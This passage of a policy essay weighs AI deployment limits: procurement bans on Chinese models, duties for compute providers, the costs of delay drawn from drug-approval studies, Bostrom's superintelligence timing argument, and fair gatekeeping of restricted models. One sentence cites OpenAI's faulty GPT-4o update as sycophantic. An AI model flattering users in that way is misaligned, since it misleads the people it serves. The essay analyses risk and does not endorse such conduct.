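Governments can move faster by setting rules for what they buy. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep technology from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, off their IT systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The recommendations of the November investigation would go further. The main ones include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Suppliers would also provide an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside their products.

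Such a list would help any regulator, because nobody can enforce a limit on a model without knowing where it is, but the list depends on suppliers being honest and knowing what they bought. An inspector could use a hash to recognise an exact copy of a model, but even brief retraining changes the hash. The inspector would then have to compare the weights directly or look for telltale behaviour, which is slower and less certain. A ban based on a model's country of origin also does not test whether the model does any good, so it would allow a useless American dosing agent and block a well-tested agent built on the Chinese model Qwen.

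Companies that rent out computing power could check on customers who run models themselves. Airbnb's use of a US-based provider shows that even an open model may run on someone else's machines. A law could require providers to verify large customers' identities, keep records of how much computing they use and cut them off when a regulator orders it. R Street notes that American banks must check identities under a money-laundering law that doesn't apply to AI companies, so Congress would have to write new rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but the bill wouldn't cover an American company running a Chinese model.

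Cloud providers can easily see that a customer has rented 10,000 chips, but not necessarily what the chips are doing, and customers pay them for privacy. The duty would therefore work best for activities that need a lot of computing, such as training a frontier model or running huge numbers of agents. It would not cover a dosing agent small enough to run on a hospital's own server.

Only an international agreement could limit what foreign developers publish. If one country lets its developers release the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download them, however strict other countries are. A breach of a promise not to publish would be obvious because publication is public, but other countries would learn of it only once it was too late to reverse. Secret copying and internal use would be much harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can find that uranium is missing by weighing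 it, but this kind of check would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place.

China would also have to want such an agreement. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open models as a Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China did that for its own reasons, it would have an interest in keeping those models' weights private, which is the main thing an agreement would require of it.

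## What limits cost and who controls access

If the dosing agent turns out to be good, patients will die because it was delayed, but nobody can say which ones it would have saved. Economists have tried to count the deaths caused by similar delays to medicines.

### What slow drug approval cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) studied what American patients had gained and lost from the 1962 law that made manufacturers prove their drugs work. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using data from before the law, Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without it, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

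The law also saved patients money by keeping useless drugs off the market. Peltzman found that this saving was much smaller than the benefits patients lost from effective drugs. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings of the drugs instead of sales.

His estimate of the decline rests on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law cut the American number by about 54%, close to the 61% fall in the raw figures. The value of the missing drugs is harder to judge. Many of the older products failed the FDA's later review, so some of the earlier drugs had little value.

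Later studies also found that delaying approval harms patients. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. *Peltzman Revisited* finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, though the makers still tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers first. These two cases support faster review but don't show that patients would have been better off without trials.

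The drug evidence applies fairly well to the dosing agent. A trial costs about the same whether a product will serve a thousand patients or a million, so a benefit test would discourage AI tools for rare diseases first. A regulator can reduce that cost by letting hospitals adopt the agent in random order, an option drug makers usually don't have.

AI models also go out of date faster than drugs. A three-month delay uses up half the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months. But customers can usually keep using the previous version, so they lose only the improvement. If the old version is worth $100 million a month to them and the new one $110 million, a three-month delay costs them $30 million, rather than the $330 million they would lose if they had no older version to use.

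The evidence does not show how valuable delay is against catastrophic risk, where a mistake could harm everyone and nobody could reverse it. Peltzman left drug safety out of the paper, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Some critics even doubt that the 1962 law would have stopped thalidomide, the drug that prompted it. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would still have reached the American market.

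### A break-even rule

A simple rule compares the two sides. Delay pays if:

p × s × L > B

Here p is the chance that deploying now causes an irreversible loss, s is the fraction of p that the delay removes, L is the size of the loss, and B is the benefit people forgo while they wait. L and B must be in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

Suppose the chance of irreversible harm is 1%, a delay would halve that chance, and the loss would be 1,000. The delay is then worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. People should therefore wait if waiting would lose them benefits of 4, but deploy if it would lose them 6.

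The value of a delay depends on s, the share of the risk it removes, as much as on how likely and how large the disaster is, though disputes about delay are mostly about the last two. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a delay that removes nine-tenths of the risk prevents an expected loss of 9, and one that removes a tenth prevents an expected loss of 1. If nobody does anything useful during the delay, it prevents no loss. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the faulty GPT-4o update, so another month of the tests it did have would probably have removed very little of that risk.

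A developer can also use the rule to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose deploying now carries an expected loss of 10, each month of delay forgoes benefits worth 1, and safety work halves the remaining risk every month. The first month removes an expected loss of 5, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6, so the developer should deploy after three months. If safety work removed only 5% of the remaining risk each month, the first month would reduce the expected loss by just 0.5, and waiting would never be worthwhile. The developer should then deploy at once if the system's lifetime benefits exceed the expected loss of 10, and otherwise not deploy at all.

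The share can even be negative. For example, a hospital that waits for a better security tool may suffer a cyberattack that the current tool would have stopped.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The rule is hardest to apply when the loss is human extinction, because people disagree widely about L. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential arguments on both sides. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and argued that delaying the spread of civilisation through space would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But because the future could last so long, he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

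In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now with a chance x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if:

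(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching if safety research reduces the risk by a steady percentage each year while people continue to die at the current rate. For an initial risk of 20%, his formula gives these results.

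| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and also when research is very fast, because most of the gain comes early. This is the same reason that s matters in the break-even rule.

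Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after a developer has built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself. He advises developing the system quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." His argument therefore counts much more against slowing development than against limiting deployment.

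In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The most obvious objection is that the paper ignores future generations, and Bostrom's own 2003 argument suggests that including them would justify far longer delays. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a heart patient decides for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. A healthy child has much more to lose than a dying man, and Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste.

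In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will still quote it in favour of speed. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but thinks it may be part of a plausible one. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means nobody should treat 97% as an acceptable risk. The paper does show that deaths during a delay belong in B, even when the loss weighed against them is extinction.

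How much risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. A developer's executives might therefore launch earlier than the public would want, even if everyone agreed on the odds.

### Who is left out

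When a developer restricts a model, someone has to choose who gets access. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that Project Glasswing left out poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities, although they are among the least able to defend themselves. It predicts that many of them will move to services run by the few large companies that had early access. Smaller software firms are also at a disadvantage because they compete with companies that can check their products with a better tool.

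How much the defenders' head start helps a particular hospital depends on how quickly it gets repairs:

time exposed = time to write the fix + time to install it − head start

Suppose software companies take two months to fix a flaw and a hospital takes another five to install the fix. An open Chinese model matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks after about five months, so the hospital would be exposed for about two months. A bank that installs fixes within a week wouldn't be exposed. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the first day, attackers would have had it immediately and the hospital would have been exposed for seven months.

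Even a hospital without access to the model can gain from a restricted release, as long as somebody fixes the software it uses. But some hospitals run old systems that have no fixes. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and $100 million in usage credits across the project. This helps with shared software, but not with a hospital that has nobody to install updates. These problems are good reasons to widen access quickly and pay for repairs, but they don't do much to justify giving everyone the model at once.

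Just Security reports that European allies were largely left out and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affect their security. The US government reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. The early preview of GPT-5.6 also needed the US government's approval, as Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*. A European hospital therefore depends on both a foreign company and a foreign government, and its access can end suddenly, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

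When a developer restricts a model, independent researchers lose the chance to check what it says about the model. The developer can give some of them access, but a researcher who depends on it for access has a reason not to embarrass it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that invited evaluators can still be blunt, but they can't replace the thousands of people who examine a public model without needing permission.

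### When only insiders have the best models

A developer can still use a model internally when its public release is limited. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a developer's staff normally have access to models two months before its customers, a six-month pause in releases that lets internal work continue would extend that lead to eight months. The developer could use the lead to build the next model, find weaknesses in other companies' software or outbid competitors. The public would know less than usual about what the developer could do.

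Governments can gain a similar advantage from early access of the kind the June executive order allows. An intelligence agency that uses an unreleased model to find a software flaw may prefer to exploit the flaw rather than report it. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, which has less public oversight, and make a coup or an extreme concentration of power more likely.

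Developers have restrained some of their internal work too. Anthropic has its 14-day wait, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that OpenAI disclosed a pause in September in training its most capable models. But both measures were voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check them. Amodei's outline would require a risk assessment as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Parekh says the proposed power to block training resembles a licence to train. OpenAI's November proposal calls for shared limits on capability but, according to Parekh, specifies no government role or means of enforcement.

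A government that can stop any training run could use that power against an AI company it dislikes. This remedy therefore reduces the concentration of power in AI companies by adding to the government's power.

### Regulatory capture

After the November essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Compliance at $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

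Anthropic also has obvious commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first proposed slowing down. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the proposal may be sincere but would also be strategically useful, because leading developers need time to deal with problems their rapid progress has created.

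Sacks has interests of his own, though arguing about motives won't settle whether the rules are good. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steers policy to benefit the industry. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had revived the debate about AI risk, was "orchestrated".

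The best reply to Sacks is that the rules would apply to frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would be far below any sensible threshold. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block his own company's training runs, which would cost Anthropic far more than it would cost a startup.

This only partly answers the objection. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify, so an exemption for small firms could leave some of these models untested. A startup would also have to pay the full cost of testing just as it became able to compete with the leading firms. A government could reduce this burden by charging for tests in proportion to revenue, and by requiring firms that adapt an approved model to test only what they changed.

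Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have required the government to persuade a court before suspending a model. That bill is better evidence of self-interest than the stricter plan that Sacks attacked.

### Losing ground to rivals abroad

A country that limits its AI may fall behind one that doesn't. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and he still rejects a pause partly for that reason. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

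In the break-even rule, rivals reduce the share of risk that a delay removes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous system during the delay and causes all the harm the first system would have caused. The delay can then prevent harm only in the other 20% of cases, so the share of risk it removes falls from 50% to 10%, and its value in the earlier example falls from 5 to 1.

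The strongest reply is that the leader can give up part of its lead and still be ahead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. An open Chinese model took five months to match Mythos Preview, which suggests that the lead is real but short. A 90-day halt to all frontier work would use up more than half of it, while a 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research would use up much less.

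The effect of a limit also depends on what it restricts. Keeping the dosing agent out of hospitals for a year gives a foreign military no advantage. Restricting public access to a frontier model may slow rivals, because they have fewer of its answers to train on. But Just Security argues that allies who can't get American models may hedge by using Chinese ones, which some American companies already use to save money.

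Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading developer can pause without a new regulator until a competitor catches up. A government can order a halt, which may last longer but could drive the work abroad. An international ban would leave fewer places where the work could continue, but it might become permanent, and enforcing it could require intrusive powers. In November 2026 Demis Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Such a broad principle won't reassure a rival unless the pact also specifies what inspectors should look for.

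### Rules for whoever controls access

Much of the unfairness comes from gatekeepers who don't have to explain their decisions, so they should publish their criteria. For a model like Mythos, a developer might admit any organisation that maintains widely used software or runs an essential service, as long as it names a responsible person and logs its use. A hospital in Poland could then see whether it qualified. Gatekeepers should also state what would end the restriction, such as safeguards that stop 99% of attack requests or a public model that can do the same thing.

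An organisation that is refused access should be told why and be able to appeal to someone other than the person who refused it. The appeal should be decided within two weeks. A developer whose model the government blocks needs the same rights. Amodei has asked for a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

Restrictions should expire unless the gatekeeper renews them on new evidence, perhaps every 90 days. This rule would make it harder for a temporary pause to become permanent, which is one of Bostrom's worries. The rule reverses the benefit test for warfarin, under which permission expires and the developer must supply the evidence. The better default depends on which mistake is easier to undo. Access to a hosted model can open automatically because the provider can close it again, but a developer should never publish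 a model's weights just because a deadline has passed.

The gatekeeper should be independent of both the developer and the government in power. It would need its own budget and technical staff who hold no shares in AI companies and are barred from working for them for some years after leaving. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors missed much of the danger before the 2008 financial crisis, and critics thought they had grown too close to the banks, so evaluators should change companies every few years. Their authority has to cover internal use as well as public release. An American gatekeeper would still be making decisions for European hospitals without European input, unless allied governments had a say in its criteria and their organisations could appeal on the same terms as American ones.
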